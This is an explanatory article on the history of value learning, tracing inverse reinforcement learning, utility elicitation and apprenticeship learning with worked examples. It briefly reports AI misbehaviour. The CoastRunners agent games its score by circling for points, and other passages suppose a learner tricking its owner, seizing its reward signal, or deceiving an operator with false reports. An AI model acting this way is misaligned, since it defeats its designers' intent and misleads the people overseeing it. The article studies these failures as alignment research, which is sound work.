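# How value learning took up inverse reinforcement learning and utility elicitation from before 2005

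## What is value learning, and how can we tell what it took from earlier work?

Value learning means having a machine learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed, hand-written objective. It is part of AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The term dates from 2011, but some of the methods are older. Between 1998 and 2004, one group of computer scientists worked out how a machine could infer what a person wants from their behaviour, and another worked out how it could choose questions to ask them. Alignment researchers of the 2010s faced much the same task. They may have taken over the earlier solutions or reached similar ones on their own, and it takes some care to tell which.

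### A badly specified objective

In 2016 Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and their colleagues described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They had used the game's score as the objective, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the way. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, the program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average about 20 percent more than human players.

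The program did what its designers had told it to do, but the score did not match what they wanted from the race. Developers of today's language models face the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a definition that fits both cases. If r* is what the developers want and r̃ is the reward they train on, then r̃ is misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from r*. In CoastRunners, the score ranks a boat that circles forever above one that finishes, while the designers wanted the reverse.

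Moving the targets could fix this particular game. Dharna and colleagues think that with a slightly different layout, or without the lagoon, the program would probably never have learned to circle. This offers designers little reassurance, because if the same scoring rule is harmless on one course and useless on another, nobody can judge an objective by reading it.

### How the problem got its name

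The philosopher Daniel Dewey made the general case in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He criticized reinforcement learning, the method behind the boat, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Dewey argued that because such an agent's goal is reward and people have other goals, a very capable one would often act in ways that conflict with theirs. He proposed instead "value learners", which start out not knowing their utility function (the rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is) and learn it, provided the designers have said what counts as evidence about it.

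*Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes from early 2015 for an online reading group, describes how such an agent could choose. It has a probability for each way the world, w, might be or turn out, and for each candidate utility function U given that world. It then picks the action a with the highest value of

sum over w of P(w | a) × [ sum over U of P(U | w) × U(w) ].

Suppose a household robot assigns a 60 percent probability to its owner mainly wanting quiet and a 40 percent probability to her mainly wanting a clean floor. Vacuuming is worth 0 if she wants quiet and 10 if she wants a clean floor, so its probability-weighted average is 4. Doing nothing is worth 10 if she wants quiet and 0 if she wants a clean floor, which averages to 6. Sweeping by hand is worth 8 if she wants quiet and 6 if she wants a clean floor, which averages to 7.2. The robot therefore sweeps, although it would do nothing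 or vacuum if it knew which she wanted. Its uncertainty about the goal makes it cautious, even though nobody wrote a rule about caution.

The same notes contrast the two kinds of agent using the example of an owner who calls certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, even by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, so tricking the owner would only make the evidence less reliable. A commenter below the notes objected that a machine that learns from labelled examples might equally well conclude that the good actions are whichever ones make the owner say "friendly", including torture. This objection seems right as far as it goes. Dewey's agent avoids the problem only if its designers have correctly specified what the owner's comments are evidence of, which is a large part of what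 they did not know how to write down.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, used the phrase "value loading" in a note to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he referred readers to Dewey, and brought the problem to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out there that no programming language has a word for happiness, so a programmer who wants a machine to promote it must define it in terms that end in mathematical operations and memory addresses. Bostrom went through several ways around this, which *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, lists: writing the values out by hand, breeding machines by artificial selection, rewarding them, letting values build up as they do in people, and installing temporary values to replace later. Value learning was another option he discussed.

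A machine may understand a goal without pursuing it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives the example of contraception: people know what natural selection "intended" sex for, but do not conclude that they should stop using contraceptives. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quoted, did not see a hard problem here. He thought that understanding human ethics was one of the easier tasks in AI, and that any machine able to manipulate people would need such an understanding anyway, but a machine with that understanding might still not pursue ethical goals.

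Soares's example of a bad objective was a superintelligent system with orders to cure cancer without harming the patient. Those orders do not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. He compared listing everything such orders leave out to defining a cat for a computer. Programmers gave up on defining cats and trained recognisers on labelled pictures, and perhaps they could train a machine on labelled outcomes in the same way. But if the training set contains happy people and no mechanical dolls that mimic happiness, the machine may well rate such dolls highly. Soares wanted a system that would notice such gaps and ask its operators about them. He worried that it might spend its first week asking about wind patterns, and ask whether brains matter only long after the programmers had lost interest.

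Researchers did not settle on one term for some time. Armstrong (2015) discussed the same idea under yet another name in *Motivated Value Selection*, and traced it to Dewey and to a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Pitt.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the older work, and a good deal of the newer, uses a single mathematical model of choice over time, the Markov decision process (MDP). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts:

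- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the agent has acted in the present one;
- a reward function R, which gives a number to each state, or to each state and action;
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following it, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest value.

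The boat race can be simplified to a single choice with invented numbers. From the mouth of the lagoon, the boat can cross the finishing line, which earns 10 points and ends the game, or do a lap of the lagoon, which earns 1 point and brings it back to where it was. Every move succeeds, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. (In a rougher sea, the boat might aim for the line and drift back.) Circling forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This is 20 when γ is 0.95, so the boat should circle, but only 5 when γ is 0.8, so it should finish. The two policies are equally good when γ is exactly 0.9.

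Inverse reinforcement learning reverses reinforcement learning by inferring rewards from behaviour, and several sets of rewards may fit the same behaviour. Someone who watches the boat circle without knowing the rewards cannot tell whether the boat is patient and finishing is worth 10 points, or the boat is impatient and finishing is worth nothing.

The boat in this example can always observe its state. If fog hides the lagoon, it may be unable to observe whether the targets have come back. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models cases like this, where part of the state is hidden. The agent acts on its beliefs, which are probabilities for each state it might be in, and revises them as it observes more. A boat that assigns a 70 percent probability to the targets being back expects 0.7 points from the next lap instead of 1. The hidden part can also be a fact about a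 person, such as what she wants, and researchers on elicitation and on alignment have both used POMDPs in this way.

### Utility and reward

Work on asking people questions came out of decision theory, whose central notion is utility. A utility function gives a number to each outcome. To evaluate a lottery, meaning any choice with uncertain results, one calculates its expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the products.

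To advise someone on a risky choice, a machine may need the person's utilities as well as their ranking of the outcomes. Imagine two patients who both prefer a full cure to partial relief, and partial relief to lasting harm. Surgery offers an 80 percent chance of a cure and a 20 percent chance of harm, and a drug gives partial relief for certain. Set the cure at 100 and the harm at 0 for both patients, so that surgery has an expected utility of 80. The patient who puts partial relief at 70 should have the surgery, and the one who puts it at 90 should take the drug, even though they rank the outcomes the same way.

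John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Real people often break these conditions. For example, their choices change with how the options are framed. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, raise this as a difficulty for any attempt to infer a utility function from human behaviour.

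Utility applies to a whole outcome, while reward arrives at each step and accumulates. If we treat an entire history as the outcome, its discounted total reward can serve as its utility. An agent in an MDP then maximises the expected value of a utility that is a sum over time. Some wishes are harder to express this way. For example, a person may want to see the sea once in her life. A reward for being at the sea would recur on every visit, so to express her wish the designer would have to add to the state a record of whether she has already been.

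"Reward" also has two senses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal the agent receives, and Soares warned that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could seize control of that signal. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward function is an observer's description of what someone else seems to want. Dewey's objection applies to the signal and gives no reason to reject the description, which is closer to the unknown utility function in his own proposal than his argument against reinforcement learning would suggest.

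### Three signs of crossing over

The older work has three strands. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed in 1998, infers the reward function that an observed agent appears to be maximising. Apprenticeship learning, as Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng formulated it in 2004, uses such inferences to learn a task from an expert's demonstrations. In utility elicitation, a machine asks a person questions until it has enough information about her utility function to make a good decision for her.

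A strand of earlier work crossed over if alignment research took it up. Possible evidence includes citations, reused mathematics, and people who worked on both the earlier research and alignment.

Citations are the easiest evidence to count but the weakest, because authors cite for many reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm credit a 2004 paper by Nielsen and Jensen with the first computationally tractable algorithms for learning a utility function from inconsistent behaviour. Nielsen and Jensen had treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a "true" utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that neuroscience might explain the departures better, and they do not build on the algorithms. Their citation shows that they knew of the work and thought it promising.

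Soares cites Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning mainly to point out what it lacks. In his example, an operator's friend must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator and report that all is well. If the operator believes the report, she may prefer what she observes in the second case, though she would be appalled by the facts. Soares concludes that existing methods miss this part of the problem, but he allows that further work on them may be a good start. Other papers engage with earlier work only in passing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, covers the whole literature on reward learning in a few lines of its related work section.

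A missing citation proves little about whether a paper drew on earlier work. Soares does not cite Dewey, despite writing four years later on the problem Dewey had named. Dewey's own paper has eight references, none of them to work on inverse reinforcement learning, apprenticeship learning or elicitation. It was probably independent of that work, but the reference list alone can't establish this.

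Reuse of the mathematics is better evidence if the mathematics is distinctive. Dewey's agent averages over possible utility functions, as elicitation researchers had done a decade earlier, but anyone who knows probability and expected utility could think of that independently. Dewey's references include the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, which covers both. An algorithm, a theorem or an unusual way of setting up a problem is much less likely to be invented twice independently.

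Researchers who move to a new subject may bring ideas with them without citing the source, or may leave their old methods behind. The evidence that value learning drew on earlier work is therefore strongest where shared authors and shared methods appear together. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has both. Russell and Abbeel, who also wrote some of the older work, are among its five authors. It addresses the same problem as the boat race, in which designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind and the agent then meets others, such as a new type of terrain. *Inverse Reward Design* treats the written reward as one more observation of what the designer wants, and has the agent infer the true objective from that reward and the MDP in which the designer tested it. Like the earlier papers, it infers a hidden reward function within a known decision process, but it uses the designer's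 written reward as evidence instead of an expert's behaviour.

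## How did inverse reinforcement learning begin, and how did its first algorithms work?

The idea of inferring a reward function from behaviour goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), a three-page text that Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, published in the proceedings of a conference on computational learning theory. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reproduces the problem as Russell posed it. An observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

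Russell assumed that the agent is optimising some reward function and that the observer already knows how the world responds to each action. In his formulation, the observer cannot ask the agent questions, and the agent has no reason to make its wishes clear.

### Russell's motives

One motive was to explain natural behaviour. Arora and Doshi recount that Russell suggested the method could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. His references include work on foraging bees and birdsong, a paper on the energy horses use at each gait, and another that proposes a mechanical trigger for their change from trot to gallop. To learn whether a horse gallops to save energy or to protect its legs, a biologist has to infer its goal from how it moves.

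Russell also had machines in mind, since a robot that could work out what a skilled demonstrator was trying to achieve might learn the skill itself. Engineers often know what goes into a good performance, such as speed and effort, but not how much weight each deserves. In the first paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Russell cited a classic of utility elicitation on such trade-offs, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), in which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain how to find the weights by asking people.

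Russell posed the problem for biology and robotics. Safety does not seem to have been a motive, since none of his references concerns it. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) published the first methods for solving the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose abstract gives two uses for them: learning skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising. The link to safety came later. In a post for alignment researchers, Steinhardt and Evans name Russell as the most notable advocate of inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values.

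### The economists' version

Russell also cited economists. In 1978 Thomas Sargent estimated how firms' demand for labour changes over time, assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. John Rust asked in the title of a 1994 paper whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality, which underlies the standard methods for solving a Markov decision process.

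Rust had been inferring preferences from sequences of choices since 1987. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how his method works. An economist who observes many people in what looks like the same situation will see them choose differently, and a single optimal policy cannot account for that. Rust therefore supposed that each person also knows something the economist does not, a private shock that raises or lowers the appeal of each action. Everyone still takes the best action, once the shock is included. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve, the probability that the economist sees action a in state s is

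π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ [ sum over all actions a′ of exp(Q(s, a′)/σ) ].

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards, and σ is the scale of the shocks. Computer scientists call this formula the softmax. The economist then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Economists want these rewards to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where a very high tax on new cars has varied so little that economists cannot estimate the effect of a lower one from past data alone. A team of economists inferred what Danish drivers want from how they buy and trade cars under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon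 dioxide emissions.

Although Russell had cited both Sargent and Rust, Rawat and Rust describe the two fields as having independent origins. Later work linked the two mathematically. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that Rust's model is equivalent to a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for randomising its actions. In Rust's model, people's choices only appear random because the economist cannot see their shocks, whereas agents in the other model randomise on purpose. With suitable scaling, both models give the same policy for the same rewards, so nobody could tell from a record of states and actions which model is true.

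### When is a policy optimal?

Ng and Russell thought it better to infer the expert's reward function than to copy the expert's behaviour because the reward function is, in a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi give the example that a slight change in the noise in how the environment responds to actions can make a copied policy useless without changing what the expert wanted. Ron Parr, who worked with Russell in the 1990s, adds in *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024) that a robot with a different body can optimise the same reward function in its own way.

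Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the expert's whole policy, the policy is optimal without noise, and the reward depends only on the state. They simplified the notation by renaming the actions in each state so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the corresponding table for another action a. Let R and V be columns listing the reward and the value of each state.

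By the Bellman equation, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1.

A policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, gives the short proof of what follows. Taking action a once and then going back to the policy is worth R + γPₐV, while staying with the policy is worth R + γP₁V. The reward for the present state appears in both and cancels. The expert's action is therefore at least as good as action a in every state exactly when P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives

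(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but this condition requires only one linear inequality for each state and alternative action. If every inequality is strict, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

A reward that is equal in all states, such as zero everywhere, makes the left-hand side zero, so it satisfies the condition whatever the expert does. An expert with such a reward would not care what happens and would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

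Suppose a woman can be in one of two rooms, A and B, and at each step can stay or switch. She always goes to B and stays there. Her own action leads to B from either room, and the alternative leads to A from either room. Staying in B for good is worth

V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ).

Starting in A, she collects R(A) and reaches B one step later, so

V(A) = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ).

V(B) − V(A) equals R(B) − R(A) for any discount factor. Each room gives one inequality, and both reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A).

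Every reward function in which B is at least as good as A therefore explains what she does. The rewards for A and B could be 0 and 1, 9.9 and 10, −50 and −49, or 3 and 3. She may love room B, find it slightly nicer than A, or detest both.

### Choosing one reward function

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They dealt with it by adding preferences of their own about what a good explanation looks like. They wanted a reward function that makes the expert's policy clearly better than the alternatives, so they maximised the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over all states. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap tenfold, so they also set a limit, Rmax, on the size of any reward. And because they preferred simple reward functions, with zeros in most states, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards. The result is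 this optimisation problem:

maximise the sum over states i of [ the minimum over other actions a of (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ] − λ × [ sum over i of |R(i)| ],

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(i)| ≤ Rmax for every state. P₁(i) and Pₐ(i) are the rows for state i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a few extra variables to stand in for the minimum and the absolute values, this becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently even with thousands of variables.

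If λ is large enough, the best reward function is zero in every state. Fischer describes a threshold λ₀ at which this happens and presents a value just below it as the natural choice, because it gives the simplest reward function that is not zero everywhere.

For the two rooms, the gap adds up to 2 × (R(B) − R(A)). With Rmax at 10, the program returns 10 for room B and −10 for room A at any λ below 2, and zero for both at any λ above 2. It gives the same answer for a woman who values A at 9.9 and B at 10 as for one who cannot bear to be in A. The program returns −10 only because its objective favors wide gaps. A robot that treated −10 as the first woman's actual value for A might work hard to keep her out of a room she likes almost as much as the other.

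### Features and sampled trajectories

A table with one reward for each state is no use for a car, whose position and speed vary continuously. For such cases Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s),

where a feature φ might be the car's speed or its distance from the kerb, and the observer has to find the weights α. The value of the expert's policy is then a weighted sum as well, with the same weights: V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, where V₁ is what the policy would be worth if the first feature were the entire reward. Once a subroutine has estimated these component values, the optimality condition is again linear in the unknowns.

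There are now infinitely many states, each with its own inequalities, so the program checks only a finite sample of them. The chosen features may also be too limited to express any nonzero reward function under which the expert is exactly optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations of the inequalities but penalized them. The program adds the margin to its objective where the expert's action has the higher expected value, and subtracts twice the shortfall where it has the lower, a factor they chose heuristically.

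In practice an observer rarely knows the expert's whole policy and has only some recorded trajectories, the sequences of states the expert passed through. The algorithm for this case first computes the discounted sum of each feature along each trajectory, then averages these sums over the trajectories. (Abbeel and Ng later called these averages feature expectations.) It does the same for simulated runs of a randomly chosen policy. Next it finds the feature weights, each between −1 and 1, that make the expert look best by comparison. It finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies being compared with the expert's, and repeats the comparison.

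Suppose a courier's recorded rides have discounted totals of 5 for speed and 1 for jolts, while a random policy has totals of 1 for speed and 4 for jolts. The first round chooses the weights that put the courier furthest ahead, which are 1 for speed and −1 for jolts. The courier then scores 4 and the random policy −3. But suppose the best policy for those weights is a wild ride with totals of 8 for speed and 3 for jolts. It scores 5, so a courier with these preferences would ride faster than this one does. The algorithm adds the wild ride to its list, and in the next round it lowers the weight on speed to two thirds, which gives the courier's riding and the wild ride equal scores. The rounds continue until the reward function seems satisfactory.

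Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on simple problems with finite or continuous states. In one of the finite problems, only a single state carried a reward, and the recovered reward function became simpler as they raised λ. These tests showed that the method worked when someone already knew the right answer and the expert was perfect. The algorithm for sampled trajectories requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem in each round, and Parr calls it an important first step but not very practical or efficient. Ng and Russell named experts who act suboptimally as an important problem for later work.

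### What behaviour can identify

By 2000 Ng and Russell knew of a deeper form of degeneracy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which adds small extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal. Extra rewards can lead a learner astray, as the points for targets did in CoastRunners. They are harmless if they come from a "potential", which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Over a whole history these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

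This helps a designer but creates a problem for an observer, who cannot tell the original reward function from any of its shaped versions. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the woman in the two rooms really gets a reward of 0 for being in A and 1 for being in B. The value of A is then 9 and the value of B is 10. If we use these values as the potential, the shaped reward is 0 whenever she does what she normally does, and −0.9 whenever she stays in A or switches out of B. This reward explains her behaviour perfectly, but it describes someone who likes switching when she is in A and staying when she is in B, and who doesn't care where she ends up.

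Now suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that the "switch" button leaves her where she is and the "stay" button moves her. The woman would soon learn to press "stay" in A and "switch" in B. A robot acting on the shaped reward would keep pressing "switch" in A, earning zero each time and never leaving the room. More generally, Rawat and Rust state that reward functions that differ by shaping give the same behaviour in the environment where the observer learned them, but can give different behaviour when the transition probabilities change. In their simplest example, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. This reward function fits any behaviour perfectly, but only restates it.

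That weakens the case for recovering rewards at all. Ng and Russell valued reward functions because they carry over to new circumstances, but that is also where the choice among equally good explanations begins to matter. Their algorithms avoid the crossed-wires problem because they allow rewards to depend only on the state. But this restriction also means they cannot represent a woman who dislikes the effort of switching, and the observer cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether the restriction is right.

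In a model with two rooms and two actions, a policy that may involve chance contains two free numbers, the probability of switching in each room. A reward function contains four, one for each combination of room and action, so the policy doesn't provide enough information to determine the rewards. Economists often fill the gap by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. They can then calculate the rest exactly, but Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly while its rewards and some of its predictions are wrong. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a preference for sparse rewards instead, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still relies on sparsity as one of its assumptions.

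*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more exact limit on what behaviour can reveal about rewards. In the model where agents randomise, and for very general sets of states and actions, behaviour in a fixed environment identifies rewards up to shaping but no further, and it reveals nothing about situations that have no chance of arising. Even a perfect record of how people act in ordinary life would therefore not show what they want in circumstances nobody has yet met.

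More varied evidence helps identify an agent's rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that an observer who sees the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can identify its rewards up to a constant. Watching the woman before and after the electrician's visit would show that the shaped reward is false. In another line of work, repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the same person perform many tasks. Some predictions are also safe when the rewards are not fully identified, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer.

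Mistakes also help an observer infer rewards, because their frequency shows how strongly the woman prefers one option to the other. If she always goes to B, the observer learns only that she does not prefer A. But suppose she chooses B nine times in ten, and the softmax formula describes her, with γ at 0.9 and σ at 1. The logarithm of the odds, ln 9, then equals 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)), so she values B about 2.4 more than A. The 2000 algorithms assume a perfect expert, which is the least informative kind. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes experts who never deviate from the best action.

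The calculation depends on σ. If her choices are twice as noisy as the observer assumes, the true difference is 4.9. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* shows that this kind of error only rescales the whole reward function. That would not matter to a robot serving her alone, but it would matter if the robot had to weigh her wishes against someone else's.

Recovering the exact reward may not be feasible when several agents react to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player whose reward depends on d unknown weights, and finds that one pair of observed strategies is not enough to determine them unless the player has at least d + 1 actions. It instead seeks a reward function that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour.

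For many purposes this is enough. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. To their knowledge, it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The model recommends routes on much the same roads as those in its training data, so it can succeed even if its reward function differs from the drivers' in ways that would affect behavior only in a different environment.

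### Wrong models of the person

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns wishes into actions. If this is unknown as well, behaviour reveals even less. The woman who always goes to room B may prefer B and act rationally, prefer A and reliably do the opposite of what would serve her, or not care and go to B out of habit. Each explanation combines a reward function with a way of acting on it, and all three predict the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a general preference for simple explanations will not rule out the last two, because absurd combinations can be about as simple to describe as any that fit. An observer has to bring in assumptions about how people go wrong, and cannot learn them from behaviour alone.

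Steinhardt and Evans show how an algorithm can misread ordinary mistakes as preferences. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted a walk. A woman who keeps forgetting her passwords may seem to enjoy resetting them.

They also simulated a more systematic failing. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about it but puts it off until the last day. One algorithm modeled her as rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work on the final day, its estimate of how much she valued finishing rose only to about where it had started, because it attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which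 people give so much weight to the present that they keep postponing what they had planned to do. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

Better prediction will not necessarily correct such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that has her goal right, but contains small errors about how the work leads to it, may predict her actions less accurately. Researchers who choose the more accurate model may therefore choose the one that is completely wrong about what she wants.

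Transport researchers have met the same difficulty. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out part of a traveller's situation, the learned reward can partly reflect her beliefs and constraints. A commuter who takes the bus because she has no car may appear to prefer buses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of error from the more familiar one, in which the model is too simple to represent the behaviour. A more flexible model can fix that simpler problem. But if people do not decide the way the theory assumes, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be theirs.

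Small errors may be tolerable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* considers demonstrators whose behaviour fits a reward function close to their true one, for instance because they are slightly mistaken about the task. The learned reward carries over to new environments with an error that depends on how far apart the two reward functions are. This does not help with Alice, because the reward that best explains her six days of waiting, assuming she is rational, is far from her own.

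Other researchers have tried to model particular failings. A common model gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), where a single number β represents how carefully the person acts. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces this with a separate β for each feature. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may take great care to keep it level but ignore how close it passes to a laptop. Her β for the laptop is then near zero, and her demonstrations give almost no evidence about whether she minds coffee on the keyboard. The robot should not conclude that she is indifferent, so the paper proposes that it ask her for an explanation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed while the machine observes it, and tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning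 how to get what she wants.

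## What did apprenticeship learning add in 2004?

Many reward functions can fit a person's behaviour equally well, so an observer who wants to know what she values has to choose among them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine can sometimes skip this choice. If it only has to do a job as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, it can succeed without identifying that function.

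Abbeel and Ng's main example was highway driving. A driver trades off speed, distance from the car in front, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both of them could drive, but they did not think they could write down a reward function for driving well. In a footnote, they suggested that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness", which is hard to express as a number for each situation on the road. Engineers they had talked to adjusted reward functions by hand until the robot behaved as they wanted, whereas people teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating.

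Most earlier programs that learned from demonstrations copied the expert by learning which action goes with which state. In one exception, from 1997, Atkeson and Schaal had a robot arm follow a demonstrated path and penalised it for straying. Following a demonstrated path would not work on a highway, where the other cars are in different places each time.

### Why matching features is enough

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the machine knows everything about the Markov decision process except the reward function. They also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), as in the continuous problems of the 2000 paper. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so no reward is larger than 1 or smaller than −1. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

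μ(π) = the expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). Suppose an apprentice's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, which we can call μ_E. Then, for any permitted weights,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w is at most 1. The courier's rides have discounted totals of 5 for speed and 1 for jolts. An apprentice with totals of 4.9 and 1.1 is at a distance of about 0.14, so the value of its rides is within about 0.14 of the value of his, whatever weights he gives speed and jolts. Degeneracy is not a problem here, because the apprentice does about as well as the courier under every candidate reward function.

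Apprenticeship learning depends on having the right features. If the courier also avoids a certain street, and no feature records which street he is in, an apprentice can match his speed and jolts perfectly while riding down that street. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward differs slightly in each state from a weighted sum of the features, the apprentice's loss grows at most in proportion to the largest such difference.

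### The max-margin algorithm

To find a policy with the right feature expectations, Abbeel and Ng used a loop:

1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights by reinforcement learning, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

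The loop resembles the 2000 algorithm for sampled trajectories, but it limits the length of the whole weight vector instead of the size of each weight, so step 2 becomes a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses the same calculation to separate two groups of points. Here one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of all the policies found so far.

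Suppose the first policy is again the random one, with totals of 1 for speed and 4 for jolts. The courier is ahead by 4 on speed and has 3 fewer jolts, so the best weights are 0.8 for speed and −0.6 for jolts, with a margin of 5. The best policy for these weights is again the wild ride, with totals of 8 and 3, which scores 4.6 to the courier's 3.4. In the second round, the weights that put him furthest ahead of both policies are about −0.14 and −0.99, with a margin of 2.4, so he now appears to dislike jolts and, slightly, speed. The best policy for someone with those wishes is to stay at home, with totals of 0 and 0. Adding this policy to the list gives weights of 0.35 and −0.94 and a margin of 0.82, so he now seems to like speed but to mind jolts nearly three times as much.

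If ε is 1, the loop stops there. For any permitted weights, at least one policy on the list does as well as the courier to within ε, but which one depends on the weights, which nobody knows. Abbeel and Ng proposed that the designer look through the policies and use her own judgement to make the final pick, and showed that she never has to examine more than k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features.

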